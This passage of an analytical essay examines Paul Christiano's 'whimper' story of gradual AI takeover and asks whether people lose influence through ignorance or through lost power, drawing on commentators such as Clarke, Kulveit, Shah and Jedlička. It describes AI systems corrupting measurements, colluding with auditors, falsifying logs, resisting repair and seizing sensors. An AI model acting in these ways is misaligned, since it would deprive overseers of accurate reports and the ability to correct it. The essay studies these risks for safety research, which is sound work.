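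But the comparison can give the wrong answer. In another of their examples, a slight change in the atmosphere slowly damages people's reasoning. If an AI compared many possible atmospheres, most versions of a person might go mad, and the sane version breathing ordinary air would look like the outlier. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to the ones humans are adapted to. They call this approach their best guess, and say it may need answers about alternative futures that an AI can't give.

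It also can't distinguish a manipulative advertisement from a friend's good argument, because if only the version of the resident who hears the argument changes her mind, that version is an outlier too. To keep such arguments, the resident has to say in advance which influences she wants. This is hard because people form their views in conversation with others, who may have AI advisers and interests of their own.

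So the reply reduces how much people need to know about values now, though the judgement still involves them. A resident can decide that she wants to hear her neighbours' arguments about the curfew, but not advice from a company that sells curfew equipment, long before she knows whether she wants a curfew.

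## Which loss the story's conclusion needs

Suppose the resident and most of her neighbours decide they want the curfew lifted. They may still not get their way, for instance because the city has dismissed its human officers and has nobody else to police it. Writing out Christiano's reasoning step by step shows where this loss of power connects to the loss of knowledge.

### The argument in six steps

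Christiano didn't number his premises, but *What failure looks like* contains roughly this argument:

1. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning makes it far more powerful.
2. Institutions across society therefore give AI systems proxies to pursue.
3. As the systems optimise harder, the proxies come apart from what people care about.
4. People can correct this only while they can recognise the gap, devise a repair and carry it out.
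5. At some point they can no longer do all three.
6. AI systems then resist any large-scale repair.

Therefore, people lose influence over where society is heading.

Step 4 is based on a sentence in which people overcome the early problems by "recognizing them, improving the proxies, and imposing ad-hoc restrictions", and adds the word "only". An AI system that really tried to help could notice a bad proxy and fix it for people, but the story assumes that nobody has such a system.

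Human understanding enters the argument at steps 4 and 5. To recognise the gap, residents have to know that the city still has 1,000 burglaries a year (knowledge of the world) and that they care about burglaries rather than reports (knowledge of their values). To devise a repair, they need knowledge of the method, such as how the police system is driving reports down. To carry it out, they need power, in the form of votes, money and officers who obey the council.

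People can repair some failures while knowing very little about how they happened. A council that knows the figures are misleading can replace the whole system with human officers without finding out how the system suppressed reports. Knowing how would let the council fix the fault and keep the system's benefits. Losing that knowledge is therefore most serious when the city can't do without the system.

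### Three conclusions of different strength

Part I makes three claims about how things turn out. The weakest is that there may never be a consensus that things have gone wrong. A stronger claim is that people lose any real ability to influence society's direction. The strongest, in the last sentence, is that when humanity has spread through the stars, "our current values are just one of many forces in the ...", which sounds like a permanent loss.

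Each of the first two can be true without the other. People still disagree about whether capitalism is good in the long run, which is Clarke's example of real ambiguity, but that doesn't mean they have no influence over it. The Dutch could name the week in May 1940 when they lost control of their country. They regained it five years later, so a loss of influence doesn't have to be permanent.

Ignorance matters most for the weakest claim. If everyone knew the facts, including where events were leading, and judged them by the same standard, people would eventually agree that things had gone wrong, even if the change was too gradual to date. If they never agree, some people must lack knowledge of the world or of their own values, or people must want different things. Ignorance of the method contributes indirectly by making it harder to see where things are heading.

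### Eight versions of the city

The claim that people lose influence is harder to trace to ignorance. Suppose that burglaries stay at 1,000 a year while the police system halves reports by sending patrols that intimidate people who call. The residents would object to this after informed reflection. The council can still legally end the contract, and nothing resists its doing so, so this example leaves out step 6 for now. The table covers every combination of the three kinds of knowledge.

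| World | Method | Values | In the city | Do residents lose influence? | Extra premise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | They know about the 1,000 burglaries and the intimidation, and they object | No, they can end the contract | Something other than ignorance stops them |
| Lost | Kept | Kept | They know that patrols question every caller, but think burglaries have halved | No, but nobody asks for a repair | They learn the true number too late to act |
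| Kept | Lost | Kept | A survey shows 1,000 burglaries, but nobody can find out why reports fell | No, they can return to human police | Returning is impossible or costs too much |
| Kept | Kept | Lost | They know the number and the tactics, but can't decide whether quiet streets are worth it | No, they can keep both options open | One option disappears while they decide |
| Lost | Lost | Kept | They think burglaries have halved thanks to good police work | No, but nobody looks for a problem | Every check depends on the system until it is too late |
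| Lost | Kept | Lost | They know the tactics, but not the number or whether it would matter to them | No, they can find out and decide later | Nobody preserves a survey or the right to cancel |
| Kept | Lost | Lost | They know the number, but can't explain the reports or say what they want | No, but their reforms are badly aimed | The reforms keep missing until the council can't act |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | They are content and ask no questions | No, a new council could cancel the contract just to save money | Someone uses the quiet years to make cancelling impossible |

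In every row, whatever the residents don't understand, they lose influence only if something also takes away their power to act or they fail to use that power in time.

Christiano writes that people lose the *ability* to influence society, and the residents in the bottom row still have it. That ability arguably isn't worth much while nobody thinks of using it. Residents who want fewer burglaries don't get them, so in a sense their intentions already have no effect. But a single honest survey could change that the following week.

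The top row shows that ignorance isn't necessary either. People who know everything relevant can lose influence if something else stops them from acting.

### Knowing everything and still losing

Clarke describes five mechanisms that could keep people from correcting the failures in Part I: short-term incentives that make collective action difficult, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity about whether things are bad, dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems themselves. Only ambiguity is a form of ignorance. The other four can stop even people who understand their situation, although the systems can also oppose correction by deceiving people.

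Collective action can fail even if everyone can calculate the result. Suppose ten cities can each save $10 million a year by adopting the police system, but each adoption also strengthens the supplier, whose lobbying then costs every one of the ten cities another $2 million a year. A city that adopts the system gains $8 million from its own decision. But if all ten adopt it, each saves $10 million and loses $20 million, leaving it $10 million worse off than if none had. A mayor who foresees this will still adopt the system, because if she alone refuses, her city saves nothing and loses $18 million. To avoid these losses, she needs an agreement that binds the other nine cities.

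Individuals inside an institution can face the same problem. In one of Clarke's examples, a police chief realises that minimising reported crime has perverse results. If he changes course, reported crime in his department will probably rise, and his career will suffer.

Even if the ten mayors try to reach an agreement, those who profit from the system can lobby against it. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators wanted to respond to problems with user data and misinformation that the company knew about.

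Dependence makes even a unanimous decision hard to carry out. Clarke asks what people would do if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been. He expects they would try to modify the network and refute the research, but wouldn't give up electricity. Dependence on AI could also deepen as people lose skills. If AI systems do most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, society will probably save money by closing most of the schools that train humans for these jobs. After twenty years without recruits, the city has no police officers to bring back. Its residents have then lost the knowledge of how to police a city themselves, rather than knowledge of how the AI system does it.

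In step 6 of the argument, the systems oppose people, and this opposition depends on how far ahead the systems plan. Clarke considers a police system whose only goal is to minimise complaints by the end of the day. It wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, but it might offer better protection to people who agree not to complain. A more general system could divide people's attention among many issues, undermine leading opponents, or cut funding for research into AI that can pursue goals that are hard to measure. Each system has a reason to resist repair because being repaired would lower its score.

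In his AXRP interview, Christiano imagines a world of 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems that are each about as capable as a human. He compares the systems to bad employees and expects that, by default, they would run most of the militaries that mattered. Even if people in such a world discovered that things were going badly, the systems could stop them from taking the work back.

### New Zealand, 1769–1872

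The closest historical precedent Clarke gives is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people living there, but by 1872 the British had a large influence over its future. British traders and settlers offered guns and metal tools in exchange for land. Tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to trade, even though the Māori as a whole were giving up the basis of their independence. According to Clarke, the British bought over 30% of the country in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

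Most early contact was peaceful, and trade made the Māori better off at first, much as people in the whimper story really get richer for a while. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, knowing that it would bring more settlers.

Ignorance played a part in this. The English version of the treaty gave Britain sovereignty, while the Māori version gave it only governorship and promised that the chiefs would keep their authority. But by the 1850s many Māori understood what was happening. In 1858, a group of tribes chose a king, partly to stop further sales of land. They had recognised the problem, agreed on a repair and started to carry it out together. In 1863, the colonial government invaded the king's territory, and a law passed that year allowed it to confiscate the land of tribes it considered rebels.

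By this stage, the case resembles the top row of the table. It is good evidence that people can lose influence while knowing what is happening to them, but weaker evidence for the whimper story as a whole. Settlers wanted land from the beginning and had an army to help them get it, so the case can't show that systems built to pursue simple proxies would come to resist people in the same way.

The loss was also partly reversed. Since 1975, a tribunal has heard Māori claims under the treaty, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation. The Māori have recovered a small part of what they lost, from institutions run by people they could persuade or vote against.

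### When institutions stop needing people

Even a police force that residents hate depends on them. Its officers come from the population, and some will refuse to beat their neighbours. Residents also fund it through taxes they pay out of their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people fairly well largely because the institutions needed them.

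They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions in line. One is explicit action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is implicit and comes from the institutions' reliance on human work and thought. People easily overlook it because no society has been without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work.

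If AI systems do the work, both kinds of control weaken. A strike has little effect on a company that can run without the strikers. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies depends less on educated, cooperative citizens. Automated security forces don't refuse orders out of sympathy with protesters. Residents of the city might still know everything about their police and vote against the curfew, but the people in charge would have fewer reasons to care.

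In this account, nobody has to plan to take power, and AI systems don't have to seek it. Each system may do exactly what its users ask while society drifts away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore reach a conclusion close to Christiano's without assuming that intent alignment has failed.

They also consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. Citizens might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that gain from replacing workers can use their profits to influence both the state and public opinion. Even a well-informed fix can create new problems. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government needs less from them than it used to.

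*Relative disempowerment*, the less extreme of the two outcomes, fits the part of the whimper story in which people get richer. If total output grows twentyfold while people's income doubles, they can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy falls to a tenth of what it was. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

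The best evidence for the argument comes from states that live on oil revenue rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states" as an example of governments becoming more independent of their citizens. But Norway has produced oil since the early 1970s and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept taxing its citizens and relying on their work. Norway's case therefore suggests that explicit control can survive a partial loss of leverage, but it can't show what would happen after a complete loss.

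The argument also doesn't specify whose influence disappears. If a few people own the AI systems and the systems obey them, those few still steer society. Most people would have lost influence, but humanity as a whole wouldn't have lost it to machines. Kulveit and colleagues think owners may also lose control because AI systems will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to supervise. Ignorance of the method may then prevent even people with formal power from using it.

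### What would make the loss permanent

Because AI systems don't directly kill everyone in the whimper story, Clarke argues that it threatens humanity's whole future only if it ends in lock-in, a bad state of affairs that people can no longer reverse. He thinks short-term incentives, regulatory capture and ambiguity mainly delay repair, while dependence and opposition could make the loss permanent. Rohin Shah agreed in the comments that dependence and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

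Another commenter later argued that none of this is enough unless AI systems seek power. In the commenter's view, depending on AI systems is not a long-term problem if people can still find and fix faults in them. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. The commenter also saw no reason for collective action to become much harder over hundreds of years without power-seeking AI.

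Christiano largely agreed. He considered the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" a form of misaligned power-seeking, and called such power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in". Without it, he thought, the focus on measurable goals might still make it harder to use AI for tasks such as improving government. He regarded that as a missed opportunity comparable to the failures of the education system, not a threat to humanity's future.

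On this view, the strongest conclusion depends mostly on step 6. People's failure to understand the systems may give the systems time to gain power, but the loss becomes permanent because the systems then use that power to keep people from regaining control. This also ties Part I closely to Part II and its influence-seeking systems.

Kulveit and colleagues describe another way the loss could become permanent. The commenter assumed that people who can see a fault can get it fixed. But YouTube still needs human viewers, advertisers and engineers, so it is weak evidence about a company that needs none of them. If people's leverage came from being needed, collective action could become much harder over time even if no AI system sought power. A reader who finds this convincing has less reason to think that permanent loss requires power-seeking AI.

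Agriculture is perhaps the best precedent for lock-in without a hostile power. In Clarke's account, farming communities grew larger than groups of hunter-gatherers and displaced them, even though farming may have made the average person's life worse for thousands of years. Farmers couldn't return to hunting and gathering because it wouldn't have fed so many people, and they had probably lost some of the skills. However, the evidence from ancient bones that farming made life worse is disputed. Farmers also pushed hunter-gatherers off the land, so impersonal incentives weren't the only cause.

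Permanently losing influence could also be less terrible than it sounds. Clarke's possible outcomes range from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies well enough to capture much of what they value. He thinks Christiano had in mind an outcome between these, in which humans would be better off than now and keep some influence, but could use only a small part of the universe's resources.

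In the comments on the 2019 post, Christiano said the sentence about the stars was probably the "worst offender" among the things that make Part I misleading about how fast he expected events to move. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. But he didn't withdraw the claim that the loss would last.

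### Is ignorance idle?

Ignorance may contribute to the outcome of the whimper story even if people lose their influence by losing power. People start out with power, so the argument has to explain why they give it up, and they may do so because they don't see what they are giving away.

Let *R* be the year in which people recognise the problem, *D* the number of years they need to devise a repair and carry it out, and *L* the last year in which they have enough power to finish. They keep their influence if

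*R* + *D* ≤ *L*.

Suppose the city adopts its police system in year 0, a repair takes three years, and the council can enforce one until year 8. The residents have to recognise the problem by year 5. An annual survey of victims could reveal it in time, but a survey every ten years wouldn't. If the council loses its power in year 2, even immediate recognition comes too late. If it keeps its power until year 30, a survey every ten years is enough. So ignorance can decide the outcome only when informed people would have time to make the repair and uninformed people would find out too late.

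Rapid progress would shrink that window. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano's best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Many laws take that long to pass and put into practice, so people would have to recognise the problem before most of the evidence appeared.

Different kinds of ignorance matter at different points in the story. When people decide whether to hand over power, they most need to know whether they will be able to take it back. That is a fact about direction, and learning it usually requires some knowledge of the method. But people may hand over power even when they know they don't understand the method. Christiano described such a choice to 80,000 Hours, in which people must either approve a plan nobody can follow or give up what it offers.

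At present, the work of deploying AI limits such decisions a little, because people often have to understand a system quite well before they can use it. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that this work is likely to be automated too. A city could then install a police system without anyone on its staff learning how it works. That would remove one chance to notice a problem, even though nobody had decided to remove a safeguard.

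Better knowledge wouldn't always have changed the decision, since the ten mayors knew what they were doing and signed anyway. Whether knowledge leads to action depends a good deal on how much people would lose by refusing. People had to know about the ozone hole and climate change before they could agree to act on either, but knowledge was nearly enough only for the ozone hole. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole, governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. Fairly few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. Scientists reached a consensus on human-caused climate change in the 1990s, but emissions kept rising for decades because whole economies ran on fossil fuels.

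Ignorance can also weaken power directly. In the AXRP interview, Christiano imagines a very rich person who gives instructions to her subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. She doesn't know whom to talk to, what is going on, or whom to hold responsible. For her, losing knowledge of the method is almost the same as losing power, because she still legally owns her money but can't use it without knowing which orders will reach someone who will carry them out.

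In Christiano's default picture of how things go wrong, people have less and less idea of what is going on and don't push back very hard. If they were really unhappy with the situation, he says, the result could instead be violent conflict. People would probably still lose that conflict if AI systems ran most of the militaries, but it would not be "going out with a whimper".

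## Which loss readers and critics have assumed

Christiano has retold the whimper story several times since 2019, and each version describes the loss of understanding somewhat differently. His readers have differed even more. Some picture miserable people who believe figures that look good, and others picture comfortable people who can't change where things are going, so an objection to one picture may not apply to the other.

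### Christiano's later versions

Christiano's *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (2021) imagines a society that handles AI more competently than he expects real ones to. AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People soon can't judge whether a factory design or an investment is sound, so they judge by results. Shareholders get paid, products sell, and cities survive simulated wars.

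In some early failures, an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the reports from it. People fix these problems by collecting more evidence. They penalise fraud discovered later, watch the city by satellite, and audit the auditors.

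The fixes work for a long time. People lose knowledge of the method early, but they still know a lot about the world. The new homes are real, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. In the 2019 post, by contrast, the police and the legislature are already hiding basic facts while people are still getting richer.

In the 2021 story, people lose knowledge of the world because they have lost knowledge of the method. Machines come to build and maintain the sensors too, and people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Some AI auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and data centres, feed in false good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries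 to intervene. Christiano had told Shulman that this tampering would come "quite late".

One commenter asked why none of the AIs doing inspections would earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that people would train systems to explain such risks if they could follow the explanations. The takeover therefore depends on plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view. He thought it more likely that AI systems would have time to help solve alignment before events became so hard to follow.

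The story hardly concerns people's knowledge of their own values. Wei Dai asked what would keep people sane if everyone could aim AI-powered propaganda at everyone else. Christiano replied that the AI in this story is still aligned enough to screen messages and tell people what effect they are meant to have. Dai still had trouble seeing how anyone could tell manipulation from ordinary conversation. Whether or not such screening would work, the catastrophe in the story doesn't depend on anyone's values being corrupted.

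In his interview with AXRP the same year, Christiano explained why people might keep applying fixes that leave the underlying problem in place. Suppose a manager scores an AI system every week, and one week it gets a good score by fooling him. He finds out a week later and starts judging it on whether its work still looks good after a month. Later he extends the period to a year, then to three. Each extension fixes every failure anyone has seen. Any remaining failure would be slower to appear or more elaborate than all the earlier ones, so nobody can point to an example.

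The bad outcome is that AI systems secure good reviews permanently. In Christiano's description, people may either be "kept forever in the dark" or realise what has happened but lose their influence because they no longer control the reviews.

Christiano also told AXRP about a danger to people's values, but he listed it among the risks other than misalignment. He said AI will do much of society's thinking and change how people talk to each other about what they want. If a world with AI and a world without it came to different views of what is good, he would be scared, even though he couldn't say which was right. A society whose values went wrong in this way would be content with them, and nobody outside it could tell it to try again. Christiano does worry about corrupted values, then, as readers who take the whimper story to be about them might expect, but he treats this as a separate problem.

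In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano treats ignorance of the method as part of the setting. He says he wouldn't understand what was going on in an Amazon warehouse today, and that even a data centre looks to him a little like an organism that somehow recovers when damaged. At present he can trust that somebody understands such things. He expects that few people, or none, will understand the most important domains, and he doesn't consider that bad in itself.

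Ignorance of an AI system's method makes misalignment more dangerous in two ways. First, developers who can't follow the system's decisions have to train it on results, which can reward it for corrupting the measurements. It might begin by flattering its evaluators or writing code that breaks their tests, and go on to falsify logs or replace the software people use to inspect a server. Second, people find it harder to step in, so AI systems end up monitoring other AI systems. In Christiano's optimistic futures, too, the systems could take over if they all acted together, but they don't want to. Whether ignorance of the method ends badly therefore depends on the systems' motives.

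### Miserable or comfortable

Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, summarised the 2019 post and its comments in 2020. In his version, people increasingly fail to understand how AI systems work "and subsequently what is happening in society". People lose the two kinds of knowledge in the same order in Christiano's 2021 story. But Pace's version is much darker. The official figures for crime, health and happiness all improve, while crime continues and people's lives are miserable. Christiano had written that people "really will be getting richer for a while". Pace warned that he had probably made the most errors where he was more concrete than the original.

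Pace's version is the easiest to attack because it involves misery, which is hard to hide from the people who suffer it. A resident may be badly wrong about the city's burglary rate, but she knows whether her own home has been burgled. If everyone is miserable and still believes the happiness figures, each person must think she is an exception. That could last for a while, but it seems unlikely to last for decades.

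But his conclusion that there is no way out doesn't depend on it. He compares giving up the new technology to a more extreme version of living like the Amish, which most people would never consider. They could be just as unwilling if they had accurate figures.

A commenter on a 2019 critique of the story imagined nearly the opposite, a world in which everyone alive leads a great life, better from moment to moment than life today, but people have little control over the future and lose more than 99% of its potential value. The commenter had recently described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They imagined a world worse than today's and still found the story convincing. This is a small, informal sample, but it suggests that readers can accept the same argument while picturing very different outcomes.

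Another commenter found a remark by Christiano that supports the comfortable version. He had written that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, but that people also care about "our fraction of influence over the future". In the AXRP interview, he said a complete failure of alignment would be close to a total loss of humanity's potential, though probably not as bad as a barren Earth. Most of that loss could be what people never get to do with the future, and the comfortable version doesn't require them to be ignorant in any way.

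In a 2019 Vox article, the journalist Dylan Matthews also read Part I as a loss of influence, describing it as "human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created". Christiano thought Matthews had misunderstood parts of Part II but had understood Part I better. Shulman's complaint that readers were forgetting about the armies was partly a response to this article.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought Part I described the present. He thought civilisation had little ability left to obtain anything that people can't measure quickly. He wrote that even his fellow commenters were nearly impossible to persuade of concerns that nobody can measure. But people who raise such concerns know what they value, even though others don't act on it. If Mowshowitz is right, people can still know what they value and lose the influence that the whimper story is about.

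In a newsletter summary of Clarke's post, Rohin Shah traced the story to "a failure to specify what we actually want". People can know what they value and still fail to specify it, as Dantzig's diet showed, so the phrase needn't mean ignorance of one's values, though it sounds that way. Shah adds that human values lose influence to the proxies, which can happen even to people who know their values well.

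Clarke combines all three losses. He expects a growing gap between how things are and how they appear, a world that is harder to comprehend, and AI systems that can manipulate what people value. In one outcome he considers, people have cured disease and ageing but have no real freedom or understanding of the world, and they spend their lives in highly addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. Someone in this position could be wrong about the world, the method and her own values at once.

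Still, Clarke's argument doesn't require all three losses, because it also relies on dependence on AI systems and opposition from them. He also doubts that pursuing a proxy always does net harm. For example, pressure on academics to publish damages research in some ways, but much important work continues, and it isn't obvious that a clearly better system exists. That example is reassuring only while people can tell good research from bad, and nobody in the virtual realities could make the equivalent judgement.

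### Would people notice?

That commenter was responding to *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by a forum user called Grue_Slinky (2019). Grue_Slinky retold the story of Dantzig's diet to argue that people try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't solve the problem they actually have, and stop using it there. Someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget about love, honour and justice. Since then, people have mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, and they don't seem to have stopped valuing things that computers can't measure.

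This argument includes a claim about the world, that people would notice bad results, and a claim about values, that they would keep caring about what nobody can measure. The objection that people would notice real outcomes getting worse concerns only their knowledge of the world. Dantzig could eat something else when his program recommended a bad diet, but a city that discovers it still has 1,000 burglaries may not know how its police system suppresses reports, and it may have no human officers left to replace the system.

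Commenters gave two reasons why history might not repeat itself. Early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore, so trying them out carried almost no risk. The whimper story may also apply only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has almost no precedent. If the second reason is right, historical counterexamples don't refute the story, but history also provides little evidence for it.

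A commenter on the original post gave a different argument that people would notice, based on how systems learn by trial and error. A system that has to reduce crime might first lengthen the form for reporting crimes. People would notice and correct this. The system would need many such rounds to find a trick that nobody noticed, and by then its failures would have made the public wary. The commenter expected the result to be no worse than modern capitalism.

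This works well for a system that can't foresee how people will react, but one that can may skip the clumsy tricks. Christiano seems to have had the second kind of system in mind. He and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later discussed the point that the AI systems in Part I aren't narrow tools without goals of their own.

Grue_Slinky also objected that by the end of the 2010s there was no particular sign of the story coming true. A commenter pointed to biased algorithms, since nobody has a good measure of fairness. There is now better evidence that proxies diverge from their targets, such as the 2024 experiments on training with human approval, but the researchers in those experiments noticed the gap.

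The remaining objection was that measurability is only one of several limits on AI. Machine learning also needs a lot of data, for example, and yearly figures for a country's economic output provide at most a few hundred data points. AI might therefore advance some parts of economics much faster than others, which could also lead to a story of failure. The same commenter expected AI to overcome most of these limits, and thought the most likely to remain was the difficulty of doing what people mean rather than what they measure. This dispute is about which goals AI will be good at achieving, so its outcome doesn't depend on which kind of knowledge people lose.

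Jedlička (2026), a more recent critic, thinks people would react as well as notice. *Why do we need social singularity?* discusses two newer accounts of gradual catastrophe, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both accounts describe changes that reinforce one another, but that both omit reactions that would slow those changes. He finds it implausible that societies would fail to reflect on what was happening to them, and argues that people have historically resisted, redirected and fought over technologies.

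Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about a situation, which may be wrong. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, people could rebel against AI because of what they expect it to do, before it has done much harm. He calls such a break, caused by the expected approach of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

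In the whimper story, then, people could resist without knowing the true state of the world. That weakens any version in which nobody objects because the figures look good. But the customers in his example ruined a sound bank. People who resist because of a mistaken belief can target the wrong thing, as happens with the badly aimed reforms in Christiano's story. They would need knowledge of the method to choose better targets.

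Jedlička's main conclusion is that gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold quite as described. This holds whichever kind of knowledge people lose, but it doesn't mean they would keep their influence, because conflict could end the slow decline and still leave them worse off.

### Better reasoning, and agents who know more

Shah wrote in a comment on the 2019 post that he somewhat expected people to solve the problem in Part I by default. He thought the story relied on human reasoning staying as powerful as it is now, but that people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. If so, AI might help people discover hidden facts, follow how a system works and think more clearly about what they want, so his objection covers all three kinds of knowledge.

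Christiano's 2021 story can serve as a reply. People in it have superb AI tutors and are better educated than ever, but they progress far more slowly than the automated world around them. Suppose tutors double the number of new machines people can learn to understand each year, while the number of new machines grows tenfold. The share of new machines that people understand then falls to a fifth of what it was. People might still manage if their tutors helped them choose the few machines that mattered most.

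They would have to trust the tutors for that. Another commenter saw this difficulty in Shulman's related hope that fairly aligned AI would help people build better-aligned AI. Such systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them for help, so they would most plausibly help by producing solutions that people could check. But if people could check the solutions, supervising AI would be fairly easy to begin with. Shah's optimism thus depends heavily on how far people can trust their helpers' motives, and the story assumes they haven't solved that problem.

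Economists study a similar difficulty called the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a company's owner, hires an agent who knows more about the job and may have different interests. The economist Robin Hanson read Christiano's story this way in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He doubted that research on such relationships gave reason to expect disaster merely because the agents became much smarter. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that this research provides little evidence for or against stories like Christiano's.

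On this reading, people know what they want but can't see what the agent does or what the job requires. The damage may be limited. Suppose policing is worth $100 million a year to a city, and a human force costs $60 million, so the city gains $40 million. An AI supplier could do the same job for either $20 million or $50 million, and only the supplier knows which. To make sure the supplier accepts, the city offers $50 million. If the job costs the supplier $20 million, it keeps $30 million because the city doesn't know the cost. But the city gains $50 million, still more than it gained from human police.

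Suppose the city then disbands its human force and can't rebuild it. The supplier can now demand almost the full $100 million, leaving the city with almost no gain. The city knows as much as before, but it can no longer turn the supplier down. The economic objection is therefore strong while people have a good alternative, but much weaker once they depend on the systems or once nobody can enforce the contract if the systems break it. The objection also measures the loss in wealth rather than in influence.

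Two commenters on the 2019 post questioned whether measurable goals would keep their advantage. One asked why a generally intelligent system couldn't pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to favour measurable goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works. The other commenter suggested that human values may be complicated combinations of easily measured goals and a detailed model of the world, which good enough proxies could represent. If that is right, AI systems might serve people's values even if people couldn't describe them, and losing knowledge of the method would matter much less.

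### The readings compared

| Reader | Loss assumed | Verdict | If the story means another loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 story | Method, and through it the world | Safeguards work for a long time, then fail completely | People who lost only the method could still judge results, so this ending wouldn't follow |
| Christiano on AXRP | The world, in one of two endings | People can't take back the work they delegated | Holds, since in the other ending they know the facts |
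| Christiano, talk | Method | Not bad in itself, but it makes misaligned AI more dangerous | Still depends mainly on the systems' motives |
| Pace | Method, then the world | Lives are miserable behind good figures, with no way out | Hidden misery needs ignorance of the world; dependence doesn't |
| Commenter on Grue_Slinky's post | None, only influence | Good lives, but most of the future's value is lost | Holds |
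| Matthews | None, only influence | People become irrelevant | Holds |
| Mowshowitz | None, only influence | It is already happening | Holds |
| Shah, newsletter | None; people fail to specify their values | Proxies gain influence at the expense of human values | Holds |
| Clarke | All three | Lock-in is plausible | Holds, because of dependence and opposition |
| Grue_Slinky | World and values | Not clearly likely enough to worry about | Doesn't answer a loss of method combined with dependence |
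| Shah, comment | All three, through weak human reasoning | People will probably solve the problem by default | Holds if people can trust the AI that helps them |
| Hanson | Method | Smarter agents alone give no reason to expect disaster | Holds while people have an alternative to the agent |
| Carlier and Davidson | Method | Economic research offers little evidence either way | Holds |
| Jedlička, on related scenarios | Awareness of the world and its direction | Societies would reflect and resist | People could still resist, but might aim badly without knowing the method |
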